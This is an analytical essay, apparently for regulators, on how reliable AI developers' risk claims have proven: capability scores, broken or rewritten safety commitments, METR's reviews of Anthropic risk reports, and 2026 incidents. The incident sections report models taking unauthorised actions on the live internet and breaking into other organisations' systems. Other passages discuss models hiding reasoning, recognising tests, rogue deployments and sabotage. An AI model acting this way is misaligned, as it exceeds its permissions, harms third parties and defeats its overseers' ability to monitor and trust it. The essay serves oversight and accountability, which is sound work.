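Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model was dangerous. Evidence that the model was harmless wouldn't refute the company's statement that it couldn't rule out the need for protections, but it would suggest that the decision was too cautious. Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic has continued to make such decisions. For example, it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", Anthropic's label for a level of dangerous chemical and biological ability.

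The best evidence on whether models of that period helped novices in a laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet alone, on tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five without it (6.6%). The researchers found no significant difference on the individual tasks either.

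Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that many experts had expected AI to help more than it did. This is one of the few cases where a direct test corrected an overestimate of a dangerous ability.

But the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. If AI had doubled the completion rate, about ten people with AI would have finished, compared with five without, and that difference wouldn't be statistically significant in groups this small. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* interprets the results as ruling out an effect larger than about 2.6-fold, and notes that people with AI progressed faster through the steps.

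Anthropic had published a standard that allows a loose comparison with this result. When it assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic estimated that the risk would stay acceptable if AI help multiplied real-world success by 2.8 or less, while a factor of 5 or more would add significant risk. In its own trials, people who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.1 times as high with the model as without it. The laboratory tasks tested only part of what Anthropic's standard covers, so a ceiling of 2.6, though just under the 2.8 limit, doesn't show that the precaution was unnecessary.

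AISI got a very different result when it asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI judged feasibility mainly with a ten-point scoring guide and confirmed some of the protocols in a laboratory.

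AISI's study tested whether participants could write good instructions, while the trial tested whether they could do the work themselves. A novice can ruin an experiment even when following an excellent protocol. The 4.7 figure also makes the difference sound larger than it is because it compares odds. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the AI group had done so, which is 2.7 times the share.

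Both results could be true of the same people. Suppose success requires both a feasible protocol and the skill to carry it out. If AI raises the chance of having a feasible protocol from 20% to 54%, and 10% of novices have the skill, overall success rises from 2% to 5.4%. With about 77 people in each group, that means one or two successes without AI and about four with it, a difference too small for a statistical test to distinguish from chance. Anthropic was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with knowledge.

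*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to test, because experts benefit from AI sooner and matter more for the most extreme risks. If so, the trial doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4 needed its protections. The absence of an attack doesn't show this either, since the protections may have prevented one. The trial also covers only models from mid-2025, and Active Site presents it as a baseline for later comparisons.

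### Who went looking

The table collects the cases with a dated claim and a later finding, along with the unresolved one about Claude Opus 4.

| Date of claim | Claim | Later finding | Direction and size | Conclusion about danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Bhatt and colleagues: top score of 0.05 on buffer overflow tests | Glazunov and Brand, June 2024: 1.00 | Too low, 20-fold | Stood at first; AI found a real flaw within months |
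| June 2024 | Glazunov and Brand: 0.76 on harder tests | Same researchers: 0.55 without the easy solution | Too high, by about 40% | Unchanged |
| Early 2025 | Anthropic: 0.21 for updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet | METR's earlier measurement: 0.51 | Too low, up to 2.4-fold | Unchanged |
| Spring 2025 | Google: about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google, May 2025: 0.73 | Too low, about fivefold | Unchanged |
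| May 2025 | Anthropic: can't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needs stronger protections | None that settles it | Possibly too cautious, size unknown | Protections stayed |
| Before the trial's results | Experts: AI will help novices in the laboratory more than it did | Hong and colleagues, February 2026: no significant benefit | Too high, size unknown | Not a developer's verdict |

Of the five tests for a stand-in record, capability assessments do best on dated claims. Developers publish scores with a release, and a second tester can sometimes check them within weeks. The conclusions developers draw from those scores are much harder to check. In 2025 OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* criticizes OpenAI for not explaining what result would have shown that the models had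 crossed that threshold. A regulator can therefore measure errors in the scores but has almost no claims about thresholds that have been shown to be right or wrong.

Most of these assessments come from the kind of developer whose risk claims would be corrected, since Google and Anthropic were assessing models they wanted to sell. Meta's assessment is a weaker case because the top-scoring model was a competitor's, so Meta had less to gain from a low score.

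The record of revised capability assessments bears on catastrophic risk, but only to a limited extent. If a developer already treats its model as capable of helping with biological weapons, its risk estimate already includes a high capability factor, so there is little left to correct. The record is more useful for thresholds that a developer still says its model hasn't reached. Even there, an underestimated score matters only if the corrected score would cross the pass mark, and a score five times too low doesn't make dangerous ability five times as likely.

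Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 23% on the software problems, where the pass mark was 50%. Applying the 2.4-fold gap between Anthropic and METR on RE-Bench would raise that score to about 56%, and the model would pass. AISI found an improvement of almost 40% from better tools. Read as a relative increase, that would raise the score to only 32%, and Anthropic's verdict would stand. AISI's figure is probably the better guide because it comes from a closely related software test, but a regulator who had only the RE-Bench gap would have concluded that the model passed.

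There are also few independent cases. Two of the three large upward revisions concern the same set of problems and METR's way of scoring them. Low scores tend to have the same few causes, such as too few attempts or missing tools. Once developers fix these, the old ratios will overstate the error in new assessments.

The biggest problem is that these cases came to light only because somebody suspected a score and checked it. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* calls its examples "cherry-picked bad stuff" and reports almost no other known analysis of companies' tests. Suppose developers publish 200 scores, outsiders check the ten that look most suspicious, and three of those turn out to be far too low. The error rate is 30% among the scores checked. Among all 200, it could be as low as 1.5% if the rest are sound, or much higher if the unchecked scores contain similar errors.

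The search for errors is also more likely to find underestimates of a model's capabilities than overestimates. A tester who tries harder than the developer will usually get the same score or a higher one, and only the higher one makes news. Finding that a model is less dangerous than its scores suggest requires a study of people working in a real laboratory, and few organisations have paid for one. An upward correction calculated only from upward revisions would therefore leave out most of the errors that could lower it.

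## Safety commitments, and whether they were kept

Checking whether a company published a report by the date it promised doesn't require the skill and access needed to break a safeguard or repeat a capability test. AI developers have made many promises since 2023, to governments and in their own policies, so a regulator who wants a long record might start with these.

A kept promise is evidence that a developer does what it says, but only indirect evidence about its risk estimates, because a company can publish every report on time and understate the risk in all of them. Anthropic's new policy of February 2026 required risk reports, and the company published the first one that month. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic decided a risk it had rated "very low" in that report had really been "low".

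Promises affect a risk estimate more directly when the estimate relies on a protection that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a developer plans a safeguard and expects it to fail 2% of the time. If developers fail to deliver one in ten promised safeguards, the chance of failure is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1, or about 12%, which is about six times the developer's figure. A regulator can make this correction only if it knows how often developers deliver the safeguards they promise.

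### The White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

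The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. A regulator concerned with catastrophe would care mostly about the six, since some of the others hardly develop models.

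Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's classifiers. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies got zero. (The results section of the paper prints 22.9%, but this doesn't fit the scores it describes. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and two others can have met only one each, which makes 8 out of 48, or 17%.)

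However, Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise. Their scores therefore measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that kept 80% of its promises and documented two-thirds of those would score 53%. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish any evidence, and too much detail about security could help a thief. The need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the missing evidence, though, because at least one company documented each of the three security measures.

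Some scores are too generous. The average for watermarking and related ways of labelling AI content was 92%, partly because companies that don't make audio or images passed automatically. The eight that do averaged 84%. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

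All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which is also good advertising. They would probably have done this without any commitment, so it is weak evidence that they would keep a promise that costs them money.

### The Seoul commitments and the promise to pause

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a promise that could cost them much more. Sixteen signed the commitments recorded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework defining when a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The details of the thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

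The Midas Project, which tracks these promises, checked them that February and found that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not delivered everything they had promised, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies. If all twelve are among the twenty signatories, 60% have kept the most basic part of the promise by publishing a policy, even though most have not kept all of it.

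The count doesn't seem to have grown since. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written after Anthropic's policy change of February 2026, also gives a total of twelve. Mistral seems to have clearly missed the deadline. In July 2026, well over a year after it passed, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still advising the company to publish a full safety framework. Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the index penalises open models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the index, but it doesn't address whether Mistral has published a full framework.

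Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The December 2025 edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, covered eight of the nine companies. Since that edition, four of the eight companies' grades have fallen, three have stayed the same and only Meta's has risen.

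These grades reflect how responsibly the experts think a company behaves, so a company can get a bad grade without breaking any promises. DeepSeek, for example, has no published safety framework to violate. Axios notes that several of the experts are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk, so another panel might have graded less harshly.

In its index, the Future of Life Institute reports that the four highest-ranked companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. This is the index's most relevant finding, and it doesn't depend on the grades. The pledges resemble what the companies promised in Seoul.

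### A kept promise, a missed one and a disputed one

Anthropic's promises are the easiest to track, because the company publishes a dated log of changes to its policy and has reported some of its own lapses.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. According to its policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), it published the external version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Its policy required a similar analysis only for models above a capability threshold, and the company judged that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it. This is a good promise to score because outsiders could see when the report was due and whether it appeared.

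In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had fallen short in four areas. Its latest evaluations were three days late, and some lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic said that all these lapses posed minimal risk, and its new policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

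A three-day delay hardly affects a risk estimate, but poor elicitation can hide most of a model's ability, as it did in Meta's cybersecurity tests. A simple count gives the two equal weight. Anthropic thought there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its own models.

Anthropic's numbered safety levels set out increasingly strict protections. In 2023 the company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, but whether it kept that promise is disputed. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, and the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that level 4 still had no public definition.

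An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The company later added that its current policy defined the capabilities that would require level 4. Lovely replied that the original promise also covered tests to warn that a model was getting close to those capabilities, and that these tests were missing. Anthropic could also say that it applied level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without ever determining that the model needed them.

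According to the 31 March 2025 changelog entry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had decided not to keep its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. Anthropic withdrew this part of the promise less than two months before releasing the model that would have tested it.

### Promises rewritten before they fell due

Anthropic has made several changes of this kind. The Next Web reports that the company rewrote two capability thresholds between its February and August 2026 risk reports, and the changelog gives the dates and reasons. These thresholds determine when the promised protections must be in place. The table lists these two changes and three earlier ones that also loosened a promise.

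| Date | Earlier promise or threshold | After the change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Define the next safety level's tests before reaching the current level | Reconsider the thresholds whenever protections go up a level | Thresholds don't come in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Protect model weights from insiders, except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state | All sophisticated or state-compromised insiders are out of scope | For weapons, jailbreaks are a likelier route to misuse than theft |
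| February 2026 | Keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever competitors do | Delay models in certain situations that depend on competitors, with the option to pause in others | If careful developers pause alone, careless ones set the pace |
| April and July 2026 | Automated research: AI compresses two years of progress into one | Overall progress must double, and AI that only offsets a slowdown doesn't count | The threshold should catch the start of dramatic self-improvement |
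| May 2026 | Novel weapons: AI can "significantly help" an attacker | AI can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | The new wording tracks the threat better |

The changelog also lists stricter changes. In 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could assist state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports.

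Researchers also learn things that can make an old promise pointless or even harmful. Commenting on the February 2026 rewrite, GovAI says that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. Mowshowitz objects, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both views can be right. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who helped develop such policies in 2023, explains that one original goal of the policies was to force companies to work urgently on protections. A company is under much less pressure to do that work if it expects to drop its promises when they become inconvenient.

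The February 2026 change also made the promise harder to check. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or soon will, has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet done so at least as well. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Outsiders usually know even less, so they could rarely show that Anthropic had broken the new promise.

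The change to the novel weapons threshold affects risk claims as well as promises. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that its models may give the relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have struggled to say they fell short. Because the new wording didn't make the models less capable, anyone scoring past claims that a model was below a threshold should use the wording in force when the developer made the claim.

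It is less clear how much the new wording changed Anthropic's protections. Mowshowitz accuses the company of moving the goalposts on its biological assessments, but also describes it as "imposing draconian classifiers on everything biological". The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one public model in 2026. A regulator would want to know which protections the old promise required and whether users still encountered them, and couldn't learn this from the wording alone.

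### Three ways to score a rewritten promise

A scorer can count a rewritten promise as kept, because the company never violated the rules in force at the time, or as broken, because it didn't do what it first said. The scorer can also call the promise withdrawn and leave it out of the total.

Eleven of Anthropic's promises show how much the choice matters. Anthropic kept three: the sabotage report and two goals from its safety roadmap, to launch some ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report on data retention. It missed three in 2024 because some evaluations were late, some used poor elicitation and others weren't designed to show the required safety margin. The other five are the rewritten ones in the table.

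| Rewritten promises count as | Kept | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 8 | 11 | 73% |
| Broken | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Withdrawn | 3 | 6 | 50% |

These eleven aren't a fair sample of Anthropic's promises, so none of the rates is an estimate of its reliability. Two of the eleven are roadmap items, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Without them, the lowest rate falls from 27% to 11%.

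Each way of scoring a rewritten or withdrawn promise gives companies a bad incentive. If it counts as kept, a company can get a perfect score by cancelling every promise it is about to break. If it counts as broken, a company that finds a mistake in its policy has a reason not to fix it, and a cautious company may stop making promises. Leaving withdrawn promises out of the total still rewards a company for dropping the hard ones.

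Classifying these commitments as withdrawn is probably the least bad choice if the scorer also publishes the withdrawal rate, which is 5 out of 11 here. The timing should count too. Anthropic dropped its promise on insiders about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the relevant security standard. It dropped its promise to keep risk acceptable regardless of what competitors did when, by its own account, the situation it feared hadn't yet arisen. People who had relied on the second promise at least had some time to react.

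### Many scores from few companies

Promises usually have clear dates, but many are too vague to score reliably. One White House commitment was "empowering trust and safety teams", and Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what counted as keeping it. Wording like this largely explains the initial disagreement over a quarter of their scores. The companies also hold most of the evidence about whether they kept a promise, unless the promise was to publish something.

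The record of safety commitments covers the right companies, since they also write the risk estimates. But a promise concerns what a company will do, while a risk estimate also depends on facts the company doesn't control. A company that changes its mind about a promise hasn't necessarily misjudged anything. Counting broken promises also favours companies that never made promises or never report their lapses.

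Most of the promises have little to do with catastrophe. A failure to secure model weights could let an attacker run a dangerous model without safeguards, so it bears directly on the second factor in the risk estimate. Watermarks on images and support for students don't bear directly on that factor, but a regulator who used the 53% average to correct an estimate of catastrophic risk would give them the same weight as security.

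The 480 scores also come from only sixteen companies. A company that publishes little will score badly on many indicators, so the effective sample size is much smaller than 480. Only six of the sixteen belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes technical reports partly to help its members meet such commitments. The Future of Life Institute's index adds 37 indicators, but its four highest-ranked companies are all among the sixteen.

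With so few independent cases, a regulator can't tell whether one in ten promised safeguards fails to arrive or one in three. It could avoid the question by giving a developer no credit for a safeguard until it is running. In the earlier example, the regulator would treat the planned safeguard's chance of failure as 100% until the developer switched it on, and as 2% or some corrected figure afterwards.

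## Developers' risk reports, checked by outside reviewers and by events

Safeguard tests, capability scores and kept promises each bear on one part of an estimate of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has also published statements about the overall risk, and METR reviewed several of them between October 2025 and November 2026. These reviews are the closest thing available to a check on the claims a regulator would want to correct. METR usually agreed that the risk was low but criticised Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

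### What METR saw and what it concluded

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), was a practice run. It argued that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act against the company's intentions and so contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model sabotaging safety research or poisoning its successors' training data. It also claimed more generally that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

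For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read an unredacted draft, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and the company's written answers to a list of assumptions. They planned to check those answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview before publishing. METR graded 16 of Anthropic's claims, agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims without mentioning them in its written reasoning, where Anthropic would look for them. METR still thought this unlikely, given its experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

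In March 2026 METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed with the rating. This time it doubted the alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to reveal a model's bad tendencies. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of. METR added that it was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

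The May 2026 review was harsher. It examined Anthropic's February claim that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, METR had run its own tests and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field.

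Anthropic's August 2026 report led to two reviews. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. Their only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. Reviewers in this position can find a weak step in an argument, but will rarely discover that a company has misunderstood its own training process.

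METR's wider access had led to such a discovery in 2025. Anthropic had first told METR that it put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the second review of the August report, appeared in November and again concerned automated research. The reviewers had a private version of the report and extensive internal data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

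The table compares the four reviews in which METR drew on more than Anthropic's own report.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | Evidence beyond the report | METR on the conclusion | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Internal critique, written answers, one staff interview | Agreed | Good enough overall, with three significant issues |
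| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Other company materials, weeks of public use | Agreed | Several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Risk from automated research is very low | Other company materials, METR's own tests | Agreed | Inadequate |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low, and progress hasn't yet doubled | Internal data, staff interviews | Agreed on the risk, unsure about the threshold | Public version understated the speed-up |

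One explanation for the pattern is that the risk really was low and METR had good reasons of its own to think so. In that case, Anthropic's weak arguments did little harm. But METR's reasons were mostly that the models weren't very capable and that nothing bad had happened yet, and neither reason will stay reassuring for long as models improve. Anthropic will eventually have to defend a low risk rating for a model capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and the flaws METR found in its arguments will then matter much more.

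### The speed-up "not yet by a factor of 2"

The threshold in the November review is meant to give early warning that AI is dramatically speeding up its own development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's policy sets two ways to meet it. The first is met if a model could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

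Doubling progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computing power. Using a simple model, Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would have to work about four to nine times as fast to double progress. So a developer could truthfully report that its staff were three times as productive and still be short of the threshold.

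In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

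A factor of 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. METR later published its own estimate of about 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3. If Anthropic's 1.97 were as uncertain as that and equally likely to be too high or too low, the true factor would have about a 48% chance of being above 2. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower the chance somewhat. Even so, the company had told the public that the pace hadn't doubled when it privately thought it might well have.

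Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. The public wording therefore matched the view they thought more likely, but it omitted their doubt, which a regulator would need to know about.

METR's own estimate came from a wider investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers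 are included.

Outsiders can't settle which figure is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This may well be a good reason, since faster competitors could add to the risk. But readers have only the weaker evidence and have to trust METR's account of the rest.

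The next statement came in a document for investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires a filing that describes the risks to the business. Zinner compares three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
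- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It said that it had reached this decision by looking at its overall pace of progress and at what it expected future models to do, not at how current models had performed.

The day before the last version came out, Anthropic published an assessment in which it said its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment covers only Mythos 5.2, whereas the filing also counts the progress that Anthropic expects from later models.

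For the same reason, the November announcement doesn't prove the August claim false. In August Anthropic described the speed-up it had seen by July, and in November it relied on a forecast. But anyone who took "not yet" to mean that the threshold was some way off had less than three months before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. A regulator could score the August report on how much warning it gave, which was very little.

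The case also complicates the idea of an uplift. If Anthropic's private estimate was about right, the gap was between what the company believed and what it told the public. Comparing public statements with private estimates would then correct the public statements but not any misjudgement in the private estimate. A regulator with the power to demand the private estimate would not need this correction.

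Outsiders misjudged the speed-up too. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Neither was selling a model, so some of the error in developers' risk claims may come from the difficulty of the question rather than from their incentives. An outside reviewer may therefore make the same error.

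### Why a reviewer's agreement isn't an outcome

METR's agreement with Anthropic is only a second estimate of a risk that neither can observe, whereas a railway's cost is known once it is finished. Several years without a catastrophe wouldn't show that either estimate was right.

A reviewer's agreement is some evidence that a developer's rating is correct, but it is weak evidence if the reviewer would often agree with wrong ratings too. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that a developer's "low" rating is correct, and that the reviewer would agree with 95% of correct ratings and 60% of wrong ones. If the reviewer agrees, the regulator's confidence should rise only to about 86%, but if the reviewer disagrees, it should drop to about 33%.

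METR might often agree with a wrong rating because it depends on Anthropic for most of its evidence. In 2025, for example, METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into successive models. Both organisations have also argued from experience with earlier models, so if new models differ in some dangerous way, both will probably miss it.

Reviewers also need companies to keep cooperating. METR was unusually open about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Any company could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions,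 and the companies had no right to approve the report. But a company with alarming results could have left unannounced, so the published record may understate the risks.

That report was also METR's own assessment, not a review of the companies' claims, so it can't show how accurate those claims were. METR judged that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

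Companies also revise their reports during a review. An earlier draft of METR's first review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The revisions improved the report, but someone who scores only the final version will underestimate how often the company gets things wrong on its own. For its March and May 2026 reviews, METR published assessments of both the original and the revised text and recommended the assessments of the originals. A regulator who wants to correct unreviewed claims should likewise use the originals.

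### Incidents during testing

Events can contradict a risk claim in a way a reviewer's opinion can't. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without its usual cyber safeguards. AISI says no harm resulted.

In February Anthropic had rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". The incident is relevant to one factor in that estimate, the chance that a model takes harmful action, but it doesn't refute the rating, which was about catastrophes, because the incident wasn't one. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that in replays of the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. So a belief that nobody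 real was involved can't fully explain the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three other incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic notes that it had described both faults in documents published with earlier models. Those warnings were correct, but developers list many faults in these documents, usually without saying how often each will appear or how much damage it could do, so almost any incident will match one of them. Anthropic's decision to raise its misalignment rating to "low" in August, citing recent incidents, is better evidence of a misjudgement. If it had fully allowed for these faults in February, the incidents would have given it less reason to change the rating.

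The other incidents happened in tests built by one of Anthropic's partners. The company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed three such cases on 30 July after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company noticed in August, while assembling material for METR, that its search had missed a set of transcripts. It found a fourth case in them, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

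That date matters because, in its March review, METR was reassured partly by Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the same model had already broken into a real system, and nobody knew. METR's statement was about public use, so the January case doesn't contradict it. But how reassuring a clean record is depends on how thoroughly people have looked for incidents. METR had recognised this in October 2025, when it advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting them.

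After the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A regulator shouldn't treat four in 481 million as an incident rate, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar. The four cases also aren't independent, since they share a partner and a configuration error.

The second well-known incident of 2026 involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR published what it called a brief independent investigation of how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in this hacking incident. It's hard to score OpenAI's risk claims against the incident. The company's argument about barriers along the chain to severe harm was mainly about people misusing GPT-5.6, so an incident in which agents acted on their own wouldn't test it. The incident would count against a dated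 claim that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to attack outside systems, but almost no incident could disprove a general assurance that the company monitors its agents.

### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

Anthropic uses its own previous models as a reference class. In its August 2026 report, it claims that experience with those models suggests that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is unlikely in the new ones. This means a serious tendency to act against the developer's intentions that nobody has noticed, even though it affects the model's behaviour generally.

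Like Flyvbjerg's method, the argument judges a new case by how similar ones turned out. But Flyvbjerg knew what his railways had cost, whereas Anthropic can't be sure that its earlier models were free of hidden misalignment, because its checks would have missed that kind of misalignment.

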